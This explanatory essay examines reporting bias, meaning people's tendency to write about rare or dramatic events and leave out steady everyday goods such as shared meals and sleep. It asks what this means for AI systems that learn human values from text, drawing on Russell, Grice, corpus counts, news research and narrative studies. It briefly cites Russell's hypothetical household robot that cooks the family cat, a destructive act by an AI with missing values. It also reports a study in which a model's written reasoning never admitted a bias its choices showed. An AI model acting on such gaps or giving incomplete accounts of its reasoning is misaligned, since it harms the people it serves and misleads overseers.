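# Reporting bias and tacit values: what a system that learns human values from text may miss

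## What a system can learn about human values from text

Reporting bias is the mismatch between how often things happen or are true and how often people write about them. Quarrels, crimes and weddings get far more written words per occurrence than breakfasts or uneventful drives home. This matters for AI because developers train the best-known systems on very large bodies of human writing, and some researchers hope that the same writing can show what people value. A value learner is a system that forms an account of people's values from data and may then act on it. If the data are text, that account starts from what people bothered to write down.

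A family that eats dinner together five evenings a week for fifteen years shares 3,900 meals. Many of them leave only brief, private traces in writing, such as a shopping list or a message about who is picking up bread. The meals that somebody describes publicly are likely to be unusual, such as the Christmas when the oven failed or the night a daughter announced that she was leaving university. If a dozen are described publicly, the reporting rate (the number of mentions in a corpus per real occurrence) is about 1 in 325. If the parents later divorce, that single event may produce a court file, several posts on an advice forum and a chapter of a memoir, so its reporting rate is well above one.

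The figures are invented, but there is little doubt about the direction of the bias. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) describes language as biased towards extraordinary events over trivial ones, and Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme had quantified the effect in 2013. Even when text does mention a meal, it is mostly about something other than what people value in it. A recipe records the food and "dinner at seven" fixes a time, but the half hour in which nobody has to be anywhere else hardly appears. The meal is a taken-for-granted good, meaning something people value and could describe but seldom mention while they have it.

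### From corpus to model

A language model is a model trained to predict text, and the body of text on which its developers train it is the corpus. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, describe the objective as correctly predicting how an incomplete piece of text will continue. At each position in the corpus the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to fragments of words). The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the word that really came next would have had a higher probability. Written out, the quantity that training drives down is

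$$L = -\sum_t \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

where $w_t$ is the word at position $t$. The sum runs over the words of the corpus. An evening that nobody wrote about adds no term to it, while a much-retold murder adds a great many. That does not settle what the trained model ends up representing, because a text can support inferences about things it never mentions. It does mean that life enters the calculation only through writing.

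After this stage, a model continues text and does little else reliably, so developers train it further. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman describe the usual methods in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). The simplest is to write demonstrations of good answers and train the model to imitate them. A more common one uses human feedback. People, usually paid contractors, compare or rank the model's possible outputs. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments as a single score, then adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher.

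Developers can also write a constitution, a statement of principles used to train or guide a model. In the method Klingefjord and colleagues describe, a language model reads the constitution and generates comparisons between answers, which replace many human comparisons. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. In the preface to *Claude's Constitution*, the company explains that it uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" for Claude because it expects Claude to reason with human concepts by default, since people wrote so much of what Claude learned from.

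A constitution can include an instruction to care about a user's wellbeing, but it cannot list everything wellbeing consists of, so the model has to fill in the rest largely from what it learned earlier. Later training therefore builds on the corpus, and some of the corpus's gaps remain unless somebody notices them.

### Russell's argument from the written record

Smart and colleagues read 94 research papers on aligning AI with human values and found that the majority never define "values". Most rely on preferences instead, often expressed as a choice between two outputs. Klingefjord and colleagues use a stricter definition from the philosopher Charles Taylor, in which a value is a criterion for choosing that is not merely instrumental. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for reconnecting with an old friend wants it to be open and to allow some intimacy. Only the intimacy counts as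 a value, because it is what the person wants to honour in making the choice.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell prefers to speak of preferences, by which he means anything a person would rather have, even something as minor as a particular pizza. The two usages differ, but both tie what people value to what they choose. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) argues that if a preference had no effect on any choice, actual or hypothetical, it would probably be meaningless to say that it existed. He concludes that a machine should learn about preferences from human behaviour, and he is optimistic about the supply of data. Some of it comes from direct observation, but much more is in books, films and broadcasts, which consist almost entirely of "people doing things (and other people being upset about it)". Even Sumerian and Egyptian accounts of copper ingots traded for barley reveal something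 about what the parties wanted.

People's reactions to an act can reveal values that the act alone does not. A record of acts alone would show that a man took a loaf from a shop, and so that he wanted bread. If the record included the shopkeeper's fury and the neighbours' pity, it would also be evidence about property, hunger and what people think they owe each other. Russell makes this argument briefly in a set of lecture slides, which point to vast evidence of both human behaviour and human attitudes towards it. Later work partly supports him. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) surveys studies that reliably extract categories of value from written arguments, and others that find recurring tensions between values in dilemmas posted on Reddit. It also repeats a warning that such bottom-up methods can reproduce the cultural and social biases of their data.

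Russell acknowledges that the material includes propaganda, fiction, "the ravings of lunatics" and the pronouncements of politicians. He answers that a machine need not take any of it at face value and should treat each communication as a move in a game, made by someone with reasons for making it. This works well for lies but less well for silence, because a machine can discount a statement only if someone has made it. People being upset is a signal that something has gone wrong, but a supper that goes as it should upsets nobody and so produces no such signal.

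A defender of Russell could reply that omissions are evidence too. People leave out what their readers already know, so a clever enough learner could take an omission as a sign that something is common ground. But people also leave out what they do not care about. Hardly anyone writes about an ordinary Tuesday supper, which they may value, or the colour of the fuse box, which they probably don't. To tell these omissions apart, a learner needs other evidence, such as a complaint from someone who no longer has those suppers, or a record of what people give up to get home for them.

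Russell also finds evidence of human values in the way people have arranged the world. An alien looking into empty houses could infer from the carpets that people like soft, warm floors, and from the vases in the middle of tables that people don't want them to fall. It would also see a table with four worn chairs. Russell's wider proposal therefore does not depend on text alone, but a model trained mainly on text can learn only about the chairs that somebody described.

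A family dinner may go unmentioned in the corpus because it is too obvious to write about. Most people could say what they like about it if asked, so an interview would recover much of what their writing omits. Fiction does include family dinners, but often so that someone can reveal an affair, and a reader who knew them only from novels and films might think they were dangerous. In that case the corpus has many dinners but too few ordinary ones, and more text of the same kind would not fix this. Some of what makes the dinner good is also hard to describe. A parent who senses that tonight is not the night to ask about the exam is using tacit knowledge, which is knowledge that a person uses but does not, or cannot, fully put into words, so an interview would recover less of it.

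### Absent, underweighted, unprompted

To say that a good is "missing" from a model is ambiguous, and a rough picture helps to separate the meanings. Imagine a system that scores each option by adding up the goods it contains, each multiplied by a weight:

$$U = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

Real language models don't contain such a simple sum, but it helps distinguish three cases. A good is absent if the model does not represent it, so the sum has no term for it. It is underweighted if the sum includes it but its $w$ is too small. It is unprompted if the model represents it, perhaps with a sensible weight, but does not mention it unless asked.

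In Russell's example of a missing value, a household robot must feed hungry children, finds the refrigerator empty and cooks the cat. It has an estimate of the cat's nutritional value but none of its sentimental value. A convincing example is hard to give for current language models, because any value a writer can name has by then been written down. The family meal, for instance, is not missing from these models, since a user who asks why people value it will get a fluent paragraph.

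An assistant that underweights family dinners might move one for a sales call that could have waited until morning, even though the calendar marks the dinner as important. If the family would rate the dinner 5 and the call 3, but the assistant rates the dinner 2 and the call 3, it will move the dinner every time. A model may also understand why something matters but not mention it unprompted. When someone asks whether to take a better-paid job with evening shifts, the model might discuss only salary, commuting and career prospects. It doesn't mention dinners until the user asks about them, and then it explains quite well what the family would lose.

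Asking a model directly can reveal that it has missed something people value, and so can comparing its answers with human judgments. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) used such a comparison for a matter of fact, testing text-only models against human perceptions of the colours of 521 common objects. The models fell short, which the paper attributes to reporting bias. A model that passes such a test for some good may still underweight it, so researchers also have to pose trade-offs and compare the model's choices with those of the people affected. Even then, choices alone can't show whether the model gives a good zero weight or omits it entirely, because the choices would be the same. Russell's objection to hand-written objectives, as reported in Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That’s a Problem* (2020), covers both omission and misweighting, since he argues that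 nobody can include every goal or weight them all correctly.

We can test whether a model mentions goods unprompted by asking an open question and counting what the answer leaves out. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) is a similar benchmark for religion in model answers about everyday ethical decisions. Such counts need a human baseline, because people also leave things out. A sensible friend asked about the evening job might not mention dinners either, assuming the person had already thought of them, and it would be odd to call that a defect in the friend's values.

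### Knowing that people value something

These tests rest on a distinction between knowing that people value something and giving it weight in a decision. Russell relies on it when he answers the worry that machines will pick up the vices of the people they study. He points out that criminologists do not become criminals. A machine that observes an official taking bribes to pay for his children's education should learn that he badly wants them educated, and look for a way to help that harms nobody. Anthropic's constitution makes a similar distinction when it attributes most foreseeable failures of AI models to harmful values, limited knowledge, or a lack of the wisdom to turn good values and knowledge into good actions.

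The same separation that protects a model from bad lessons also means it can describe the family meal well and give it no weight. The model's own explanations don't reliably reveal what it gives weight to, either. *Value Leakage* (2026) studied, among other tasks, how Claude Opus 4.8 chose activities, and classified the written reasoning behind choices that showed a bias. The raw reasoning sometimes included the point that a model cannot choose truly at random, but never an admission of bias. The experiment concerned the model's own leanings, not its picture of other people's, but it is still a reason to check what a model chooses as well as what it writes.

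How directly a system's estimate of human values affects its behaviour depends on its design. In Russell's proposal, the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, so its weights are its estimates of how much people care about different things. If it learns from text and underestimates how much people care about suppers, it will give suppers too little weight in its decisions, with any losses that result. Developers of a language model set its behaviour partly through feedback and a constitution, which could in principle correct a bad estimate or distort a good one.

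### Models trained on more than text

The leading models of 2026 are multimodal, meaning they are trained on images, sound or video as well as text, and some of the older findings about reporting bias do not apply to them. *Event knowledge in large language models* noted in 2022 that models with multimodal training overcame this bias for visual concepts better than text-only models did. For example, a model can learn from pictures that bananas are yellow, even if the text it is trained on rarely mentions their color.

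Pictures are less helpful for learning how much people value something. A photograph of a family supper shows the food and who sat beside whom, but not that the father turned down a promotion to be there. People also choose what to photograph, as they choose what to write about, and they probably photograph birthdays more than ordinary meals. Continuous video from inside homes would be less selective, but few families would agree to it. A model in 2026 can therefore learn most of what people care about at such a meal only if someone chose to record it.

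## Why people leave the obvious out of what they write

Anyone deciding whether to write about a meal has a reader in mind and some idea of what that reader already knows. The philosopher Paul Grice gave the best-known account of how such guesses shape what people say. His *Logic and Conversation* (1975) treats talk as a cooperative activity in which each person contributes what the exchange requires. Under his maxim of quantity, speakers should be as informative as the exchange requires and no more. He compared this to mending a car, where someone who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six.

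Rudinger's lecture slides *Bias in Text* (2017) give an example of each way to break the maxim. If a friend asks a student what she is doing, "breathing, and occasionally blinking" is true but omits what the friend wanted to know. "Reading a paper for class" answers the question, and adding that the paper is poorly stapled gives more detail than the friend asked for.

Grice had doubts about the rule against saying too much, since a speaker who breaks it may only be wasting time. But he also noticed that listeners can be misled because they assume the extra information has a point. In one of his examples, someone asks how a friend is getting on in his job at a bank, and hears that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The listener would assume there was a reason to mention prison. Similarly, if a woman tells her colleagues that her whole family had dinner together last night,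 they may think this is rare.

Experiments with invented objects support this. In *Remarkable Features* (Bergey, 2023), adults heard requests such as "pass me the green toma" and then judged how common it was for tomas to be green. They judged a feature to be less common when the speaker had mentioned it, even if the speaker had needed the word to identify the right object. Stating the obvious can therefore mislead listeners as well as bore them, which gives people a reason not to mention the ordinary things they value, however much they care about them.

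### Expected statements carry little information

Information theory puts a number on how little an expected statement tells a reader. The surprisal of a statement $x$ is

$$s(x) = -\log_2 p(x)$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability the reader gave it beforehand, and the unit is the bit. Suppose a family puts the chance of a crash on the drive home at 1 in 1,000. News of a crash then carries about 10 bits, and news of a safe arrival about 0.0014. Over 1,000 drives, the 999 safe arrivals together carry 1.4 bits, still far less than the single crash. If people wrote in proportion to surprisal, crashes would fill about seven times as much text as safe arrivals, which are 999 times as common.

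*Brown Bear, Brown Bear, What Do You See?* (Taliaferro and Schulz, 2026) cites earlier findings that predictable words are shorter and that speakers tend to omit words that the context makes probable. Speakers also tend to omit predictable facts about objects. *Stored object knowledge and the production of referring expressions* describes an experiment by Sedivy in which people told a partner which of two drawings to move. The proportion who mentioned colour was roughly thirty per cent lower for things with a predictable colour, such as yellow bananas, than for things like yellow cars.

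A language model's training loss is also a sum of surprisals, but it uses the model's probabilities, while the surprisal here uses the probabilities the writer thinks the reader would assign. Surprisal doesn't measure whether readers care about the information. A refrigerator's ten-digit serial number carries about 33 bits for anyone who hasn't seen it, but readers of a memoir have no use for it.

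### Counting mentions on the web

The reporting rate links what happens in the world to what ends up in a corpus:

$$\text{mentions} = \text{occurrences} \times \text{reporting rate}$$

Word counts reflect only what people wrote, and in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme set out to show how badly they can mislead. Researchers building programs to extract general knowledge from text then typically assumed that the more often a claim appeared, the more likely it was to be true. Even Cyc, a knowledge base that people wrote by hand, once concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because it included only famous people from that period.

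Gordon and Van Durme took counts of short phrases from Google's Web 1T data, which covers about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. They also used Knext, a program that parses sentences from books, newspapers, Wikipedia and blogs and turns them into general claims such as "a person may have a spleen". In the web data, "murdered" occurs 2,843,529 times, "breathed" 725,034 times and "hugged" 610,040 times. "Was late" occurs 368,922 times and "was on time" 23,997 times.

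These counts need some care, because "It was late" usually refers to the hour and "breathed" includes sighs of relief. Knext, which works from whole sentences, still extracted 31,168 claims that a person may be late and only 14 that a person may be on time. But it extracted more claims about breathing (41,215) than about murder (16,890), reversing the earlier order. Gordon and Van Durme attribute such differences at least partly to the program's filters, which discard any mention of murder without a victim. Whether murder outranks breathing therefore depends on the method. Even so, by either count, breathing gets remarkably little text for something people do some 20,000 times a day.

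Body parts make a neater test. Nearly everyone has a head and a gallbladder, so the ratio of mentions is about equal to the ratio of reporting rates. Phrases such as "my head" and "her head" appear 18,907,427 times in the web data, and the same kinds of phrases for gallbladders appear 17,419 times, a ratio of nearly 1,100 to one.

For crashes, Gordon and Van Durme could set mentions beside official statistics. The last column here divides one by the other.

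| Vehicle | US crashes in 2006 | Mentions in the web data | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Aeroplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,300 |

A system that counted each mention of a crash in text as a separate crash would estimate that aeroplanes account for 23 per cent of crashes, when their true share is about 1 in 53,500.

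The mentions come from the whole web and may refer to crashes in any year or country, or in films, while the crash counts cover only the United States in 2006. A rate of 0.4 therefore doesn't mean that four car crashes in ten are mentioned on the web. The comparison between vehicles is more robust. An aeroplane crash gets about 18,000 times as many mentions as a car crash. The difference in scope could explain that on its own only if aeroplanes' share of the crashes people write about were thousands of times their share of American crashes that year.

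### Gordon and Van Durme's hypotheses

Gordon and Van Durme attribute the distortion to two pressures on anyone who communicates. The first is to be informative, as Grice's maxim requires. The second is to be interesting, which they consider a psychological or social pressure, and which would cover an appetite for bad news. They offer five hypotheses and give examples, but don't test them systematically.

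One reason is that the more people expect something, the less likely anyone is to make it the main point of an utterance. People mention that a man has one leg or that a pencil is blue, but hardly ever that a man has two legs or that a pencil is yellow. Obvious facts still appear as background, as when someone's complaint that both her legs hurt implies that she has two.

Bergey, Morris and Yurovsky (2020) tested this hypothesis in *Children hear more about what is atypical than what is typical*, using recordings of 64 children and their parents at home in the Chicago area. They extracted 1,901 adjective-noun pairs from the parents' speech and asked online raters questions such as how common it is for a cow to be brown. Parents mostly used adjectives for features that the raters thought uncommon. *Language selectively encodes atypical features of the world* extended the work to nearly 5,000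 pairs and found the same result when adults talked to each other and when the children themselves spoke.

Being rare is not enough to get something written about, however. A scratch on the left bicep may be less common than a pregnancy, but Gordon and Van Durme point out that it usually matters too little to mention. They also expect reporting bias to vary by genre, since sports pages over-report matches and business papers over-report business.

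Gordon and Van Durme also hypothesize that some knowledge is so basic that nobody states it, because it is innate or because people acquire it before they can speak. Most of their examples are physical, such as that an object can't be in two places at once. But they also include that people act for reasons, such as to get food or pleasure and to avoid suffering or loss. Any account of human values starts from that fact. "Nobody states it" is too strong, since philosophers and psychologists state such things as part of their work, and Gordon and Van Durme do so in making the point. But these statements do seem to be very rare compared with the number of actions they explain.

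### Do people write more about what they value?

Gordon and Van Durme's remaining hypothesis is a reason to worry less about learning values from text. They propose that the more people value something, the more likely they are to give information about it, even when the information is unsurprising. If so, people who don't bother to mention breathing might still write about what they value, which is what a value learner needs. They also note that distorted frequencies can be useful. If a system is told only that John is a person, it is more useful to infer that he has a job than that he has skin cells, and text is a good guide to which of these facts people care about.

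Their examples support the narrower claim that people's values affect which details they report once an event has given them a reason to write. Reports of a forest fire in California mention the homes it destroyed and the people it killed, but seldom the chipmunks. That is good evidence of what people value, but it exists only because there was a fire. On the thousands of days when the same houses stood undamaged, their value gave nobody a reason to report on them.

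In the other example, brown hair is extremely common and still gets 594,997 mentions in the web data, compared with 382,989 for red hair. But people mention hair colour to help someone picture a person, and few of them especially value brown hair. Red hair also gets far more mentions than its share of the population would suggest, so what people expect still affects what they mention.

In the same data, "won the race" occurs more than six times as often as "lost the race", although most races have at least as many losers as winners. People evidently over-report some good things too. But a win is both prized and unlikely, so we can't tell from the count whether people write about it because they value it or because it is unusual. The hypothesis needs a harder test, using goods that people value highly and mostly expect to have.

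Health is the best case for the hypothesis. Birth announcements often add that mother and baby are doing well. If readers thought this 99 per cent likely, the statement carries less than 0.02 bits of information, but they would worry if it were missing. Surprisal measures how unlikely the news was, not how much it mattered. Here the alternative is so bad that even a small chance of it justifies a sentence, and the same is true of an all-clear after a scan. A healthy person's health is just as valuable on an ordinary day, but nobody is waiting for news of it, so there is less reason to mention it.

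People mostly write about sleep when they don't get it. In *Using Textual Patterns to Learn Expected Event Frequencies*, Gordon and Schubert estimated how often everyday events happen partly from complaints such as "Bob hasn't slept in two days". Few people would write that Bob hasn't slept in two hours. Even plain words for frequency tend to appear in extraordinary claims, such as almost daily clashes between students and security forces. Parents of a newborn are an exception, since they readily tell people that she slept through the night. They do so because they have stopped expecting sleep, although they value it no more in principle than they did a year earlier.

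The record on **safety** is more mixed. People do report safe arrivals, but usually in a private message to someone who is worried about them. Crashes reach the public record, as do safety rules, from speed limits to warnings about using hairdryers near the bath. A value learner could work out from the rules alone that people care a great deal about not getting hurt, even without any accounts of uneventful drives.

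Companionship has fewer rules and warnings to protect it. People write about it at turning points, such as a wedding, a quarrel or a move to another city. In ordinary company they talk a great deal, but about other things. Grice gives the example of a chat over a wall, where the only common aim may be that each person goes along with the other's passing interests. A transcript would contain remarks about the weather and somebody's hedge, but perhaps nothing about why the two people stood there for twenty minutes.

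Valuing something therefore does most to make people write about it when the outcome is in doubt and somebody is waiting to hear it, or when they think it needs rules to protect it. When a good is steady and both writer and reader take it for granted, people are less likely to mention it, even though they value it. A system that learns from text is unlikely to miss entirely that people value sleep or company. It is more likely to underestimate how much they do, because people write least about the ordinary days on which they enjoy them.

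### Writing for outsiders

What counts as obvious depends on the reader. Rudinger adds to the hypothesis about genre that writers assume different audiences know different things. A manual tells the owner to plug the machine in, and a recipe for beginners explains how to tell when an onion is soft. A family about to host an exchange student may write to say that everyone eats together at seven and leaves their phones in the hall, which family members have never needed to write to each other.

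Of the texts measured so far, books for small children state the obvious most often. Romero and Razniewski (2022), in *Do Children Texts Hold The Key To Commonsense Knowledge?*, looked for thousands of basic facts, such as that alligators are green, in 496 books for ages one to six. The books stated these facts about three times as often per sentence as general web text, and five times as often per word. The rate in books for readers of about 12 to 14 was almost the same as on the web, so writers seem to assume that readers know these facts by that age. However, there is little text for small children. These books came to 2 megabytes, compared with 305 gigabytes for the web collection.

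Talking to a child doesn't remove the bias either. Bergey and colleagues found that parents mentioned typical features more often to younger children, but even with 14-month-olds, most of the adjectives they used described something unusual. Adults also seem to add redundant information only where it helps. In an experiment by Taliaferro and Schulz, 240 people recorded instructions for finding a shape on a screen, and they added unnecessary colour words more often when they believed the listener would be a child rather than an adult. In a later experiment, where naming the colour would not have made the search faster, speakers used colour words no more often for children than for adults.

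Text written for outsiders can add only so much about values, because writers spell out what readers need in order to do something. A reader can follow a recipe or turn up for dinner at seven without knowing why anyone enjoys the meal. A letter to an exchange student might give the time of dinner and the rule about phones, but it may well leave out that dinner is the part of the day the parents look forward to.

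Asking people directly can get them to write what they would otherwise leave out. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) had people caption the same 100 photographs under four sets of instructions. With the instructions from COCO, a widely used collection of captioned pictures, 2 per cent of captions included a negation (such as "there are no parrots") and 2 per cent described what came before or after. When the instructions asked for these things, the figures rose to 52 and 44 per cent. The COCO instructions told people not to describe the past or future, which might explain the low figure for time. But with two other sets of instructions, which asked for counts and positions, 0 and 1 per cent of captions described what came before or after.

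Kamath and colleagues conclude that the missing information was not hard to put into words, since people supplied it when asked. Longer captions didn't solve the problem, because they mostly added more of what people already tended to include. The missing information was about photographs, and what people value may be harder to describe. If the same is true of the goods people take for granted, they could write about many of them on request, but the person asking would have to know which ones to ask about.

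## What news and fiction over-report

If nine thousand households in a town eat dinner one evening and one kitchen catches fire, the local paper reports the fire. Its editor chooses which event to report and then how to word it. "Family of five escapes blaze" and "Blaze destroys family home" may both be true of the same fire. Selection and wording can bias a report in different directions. What the paper omits depends mostly on selection, but wording is much easier to count, so a lot of the research measures wording instead.

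Journalism researchers use the term news values for the qualities that make an event worth reporting. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a review of media incentives and psychologists' picture of human nature, reports that very negative, large or unexpected events regularly move up the running order and onto the front page. An ordinary dinner has none of these qualities. Television producers lead with crime and violence because those stories hold an audience. Unexpected events are informative in Grice's sense, but the preference for negative events filters the news further.

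Printing more good news would still leave out ordinary events, such as a dinner, because good news is usually about a rescue or a medal. *How should we approach negative news in the media?* describes positive news as often overlooked and emotionally neutral news as scarce.

### Testing headlines on real readers

The best experimental evidence on news concerns wording. Upworthy, an American website known for viral stories, routinely showed randomly chosen visitors different headlines for the same story and compared the clicks. Editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines per story, and the most promising were tested. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analysed 22,743 of these tests, run from 2013 to 2015. They kept the 12,448 in which the headline varied, with 53,699 headlines and about 2.8 million clicks. They counted positive and negative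 words with a standard dictionary and estimated how each affected the click-through rate, the number of clicks divided by the number of times a headline was shown.

In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click-through rate by a relative 2.3 per cent and each positive word lowered it by a relative 1.0 per cent. One negative word would raise the average rate of 1.39 per cent to about 1.42 per cent, or three more clicks for every 10,000 showings. That is tiny for a single story, but it could add up for a website that tests its headlines and keeps those that get the most clicks.

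The results fit the newsroom rule "if it bleeds, it leads" only loosely. As Robertson and colleagues had predicted, words for sadness increased clicks and words for joy reduced them, but words for fear also reduced clicks and words for anger had no clear effect. The word counts are also crude. The dictionary counts the "kind" in "kind of important" as positive, and the second most common positive word in the headlines is "pretty", which is often just an adverb. The main result still held with two other dictionaries.

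The finding also held after a fault was discovered in the data. J. Nathan Matias (2024), who had helped to publish the Upworthy archive, reported that visitors had probably not seen headlines at random in 22 per cent of the tests. His team's best guess was a problem with the website's cache. In *Correction to: The Upworthy Research Archive*, Matias, Munger and colleagues put the number at 7,004 tests between June 2013 and January 2014. Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without the doubtful tests and got nearly identical results. Another team, which compared 24,333 pairs of headlines, also found that negative emotion words raised clicks. Both teams studied readers of the same website, so their agreement is more a check on the analysis than a replication. Later work has studied sharing rather than clicks, and its title states the result, *Negative online news articles are shared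 more to social media*.

Each Upworthy test compared headlines for a single story, so the experiments don't show which events people would rather read about. In *Cross-national evidence of a negativity bias in psychophysiological reactions to news* (2019), Soroka, Fournier and Nir came closer to answering that question by comparing reactions to different stories. They showed real television-style news videos to people in 17 countries on six continents and recorded their bodily responses. On average, skin conductance (a measure of sweating) and heart-rate variability were higher during negative stories than during positive ones. Soroka and colleagues argue that a human tendency to pay more attention to bad news is a likelier cause of negative news around the world than journalists' habits.

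According to the University of Michigan's *News consumers differ widely in their preferences for negative or positive content*, the average difference was not statistically significant in every country, and individuals varied so much that the researchers see a large audience for positive news as well. Sweating is also poor evidence of what someone values. A viewer may react strongly to a house fire and hardly at all to a film of a family eating, yet care far more about eating with her own family than about anything on the news.

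### Why plots need trouble

A novelist could write about any of the nine thousand dinners without waiting for a fire, but few do. *Spoiler Alert* (Sui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) summarises theories of narrative that suggest why. According to these theories, a plot raises a high-stakes question early, keeps it open until the end, and has to keep departing from what readers expect, and readers feel more tension when the possible outcomes are further apart. Whether supper will be ready at seven is a poor question for a plot because the answer is probably yes, and otherwise supper will only be a little late.

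In 1928 Vladimir Propp, a Russian folklorist, broke folk tales down into standard events and gave each a symbol. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (Rettberg and Wigers, 2025) reproduces his formula for a tale in which a tsar's three daughters go walking and a dragon kidnaps them. Three heroes fight the dragon, rescue the daughters and return for their reward. The formula begins with the walk and has no symbol for the tsar's life at home with his daughters, which the heroes are fighting to restore.

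Reagan and colleagues (2016) used a computer to look for common patterns in 1,327 works of English fiction from Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly out-of-copyright books. The study is also a chapter of Reagan's thesis, *Towards a science of human stories* (2017). They scored successive segments of each book by how happy the words were, which gave a curve from beginning to end. *Three Stage Narrative Analysis; Plot-Sentiment Breakdown, Structure Learning and Concept Detection* (2025) explains how they grouped the curves. One method found a few basic curves that could be added together to approximate the rest, another sorted books into clusters, and a third used a neural network to generate curves similar to those in the collection.

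The methods agreed on six shapes:

- rise ("rags to riches")
- fall ("tragedy")
- fall, then rise ("man in a hole")
- rise, then fall ("Icarus")
- rise, fall, rise ("Cinderella")
- fall, rise, fall ("Oedipus")

Five of the six story arcs include a fall, and the other starts at a low point. Stories with the Icarus, Oedipus and man-in-a-hole arcs were downloaded most, according to *A Survey on Sentiment and Emotion Analysis for Computational Literary Studies* (2018).

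This evidence that fiction needs trouble is weaker than it looks. The methods detect patterns of rise and fall in the curves, so they would be unlikely to identify a flat curve as a type even if many books were fairly flat. A curve of happy and sad words is also only a rough guide to how the characters are doing.

### Learning values from stories

Stories are nevertheless full of the acts and reactions that Stuart Russell wants machines to learn from. In *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison hypothesised that a machine that could understand stories could learn the values "tacitly held by the culture" that produced them. Riedl told Popular Science, in *How Can We Teach Morals To Robots?*, that stories might be "the most expedient means in the absence of a human user manual".

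Georgia Tech's announcement of the work (2016) calls the system Quixote. It built on an earlier program, Scheherazade, which collected plots from people online and combined them into a plot graph, a map of which actions normally follow which. According to Innovation Toronto's article, Quixote converted the graph into a reward signal for a machine that learns by trial and error. The machine earned reward for acting like the protagonist and lost it for acting at random or like the antagonist.

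Suppose the plots are about eating in a restaurant. In nearly all of them, the customer orders, eats, pays and leaves. A machine whose only goal was to get fed might walk out without paying, but the plot graph would penalize that without anyone having to write a rule against it.

This design avoids some of the reporting bias because people supply the plots on request and, like Kamath's caption writers, can include routine steps that they would otherwise leave out. Published fiction usually omits these steps. A character in a novel seldom pays a restaurant bill unless the payment matters to the plot, for example because she can't afford it.

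Plots are good at showing values that people have to fight for or choose between, such as loyalty and justice, because characters visibly give something up for them. Sleep, company and regular meals are more often in the background. When a detective works through the night and misses dinner with her daughter, the missed dinner serves to show how dedicated or lonely she is. A perceptive reader can infer that the dinner matters, because otherwise she would lose nothing by missing it, but a machine rewarded for acting like the protagonist would miss the dinner too.

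### Positive words about bad events

Writers' vocabulary leans positive even though they select so much trouble to write about. In *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias* (2014), Dodds, Frank and colleagues had people judge the emotional content of about 100,000 words from 24 corpora in 10 languages. They found a positive bias that hardly depended on how often people used a word. *Positivity of the English language* (2011), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, also found that positive words strongly outnumber negative ones in English.

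This is a serious objection to any claim that text is simply negative. It is compatible with negative selection, though, because a report of a bad event is full of words for good things. "Neighbours brought food to the family after fire destroyed their home" has four words that most people would probably rate as pleasant (neighbours, food, family, home) and two that they wouldn't. The positive share of a corpus's emotional words can be written as

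$$P = \sum_k s_k q_k$$

where $s_k$ is the share of those words that occur in text about events of kind $k$, and $q_k$ is the proportion of them that are positive. Suppose bad events account for 80 per cent of the emotional words and good events for 20 per cent. If half the emotional words about bad events are positive, and 70 per cent of those about good events, then $P = 0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.54$. Most of the emotional words are positive even though most of the text is about something going wrong.

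Upworthy's headlines also contained slightly more positive words than negative ones (2.83 per cent of all words against 2.62 per cent), but the negative words drew more clicks. *Positivity of the English language* notes that a surplus of positive words is compatible with evidence that negative emotions are more potent and varied.

The positive lean in text partly helps a value learner. People often name things they like, even when they are reporting disasters, so a system could learn that homes and families are good to have. It would learn much less about how good an ordinary evening at home is compared with, say, a promotion.

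### Writing that stays at home

Some genres depend less on trouble than news and adventure stories do. Samuel Pepys, who kept a diary in London in the 1660s, recorded what he ate, whom he ate with and, at the end of many entries, that he went to bed. Much of Elizabeth Gaskell's novel *Cranford* (1853) is about tea, visits and the best way to save candles. Lyric poems don't need a plot. Robert Hayden's "Those Winter Sundays" describes a taken-for-granted good in 14 lines: a father gets up in the cold to light the fires, and "No one ever thanked him".

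Such writing gives a model trained on a broad collection of books some careful descriptions of ordinary life. But there is too little of it to offset everything else, and most diaries never reach a corpus. It is also subject to the usual pressure to include dramatic events. In *Cranford*, the heroine's neighbours show how much she means to them only after a bank fails.

Personal blogs are the closest thing to diaries that the web has in large quantities. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) measured narrative features across Dolma, an openly documented training corpus. Blogs, creative writing, user reviews and comment sections scored high on focalization, or telling things from a particular viewpoint. People might mention enjoying breakfast in this sort of text, but the focalization score doesn't measure whether they do.

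### How much of a corpus is news or fiction

Developers seldom publish enough detail to show exactly how much fiction their models are trained on. Elkins (2026), in *The AI-Fiction Paradox*, notes that OpenAI gave two book collections a sampling weight of 8 per cent each when it trained GPT-3, but never documented their contents. More is known about Books3, which Meta used to train its Llama models. About a third of its titles, roughly 60,000, are fiction, ranging from works by Nobel laureates to self-published erotica. Developers evidently wanted such books enough to take legal risks, but Elkins cautions that court records don't show whether fiction itself improved the models.

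The *1.5-Pints Technical Report* (2024) lists the sources of one small model's 57-billion-token training corpus (tokens are words or fragments of words). Public-domain books and Project Gutenberg, including nonfiction, together make up 7.7 per cent of it. Scientific papers make up more than twice as much, and computer code nearly three times as much. A general web collection makes up another 40 per cent, and any news in it is not listed separately. Fiction from books is therefore less than a sixth of the training mixture for both this model and GPT-3, though web pages will add some.

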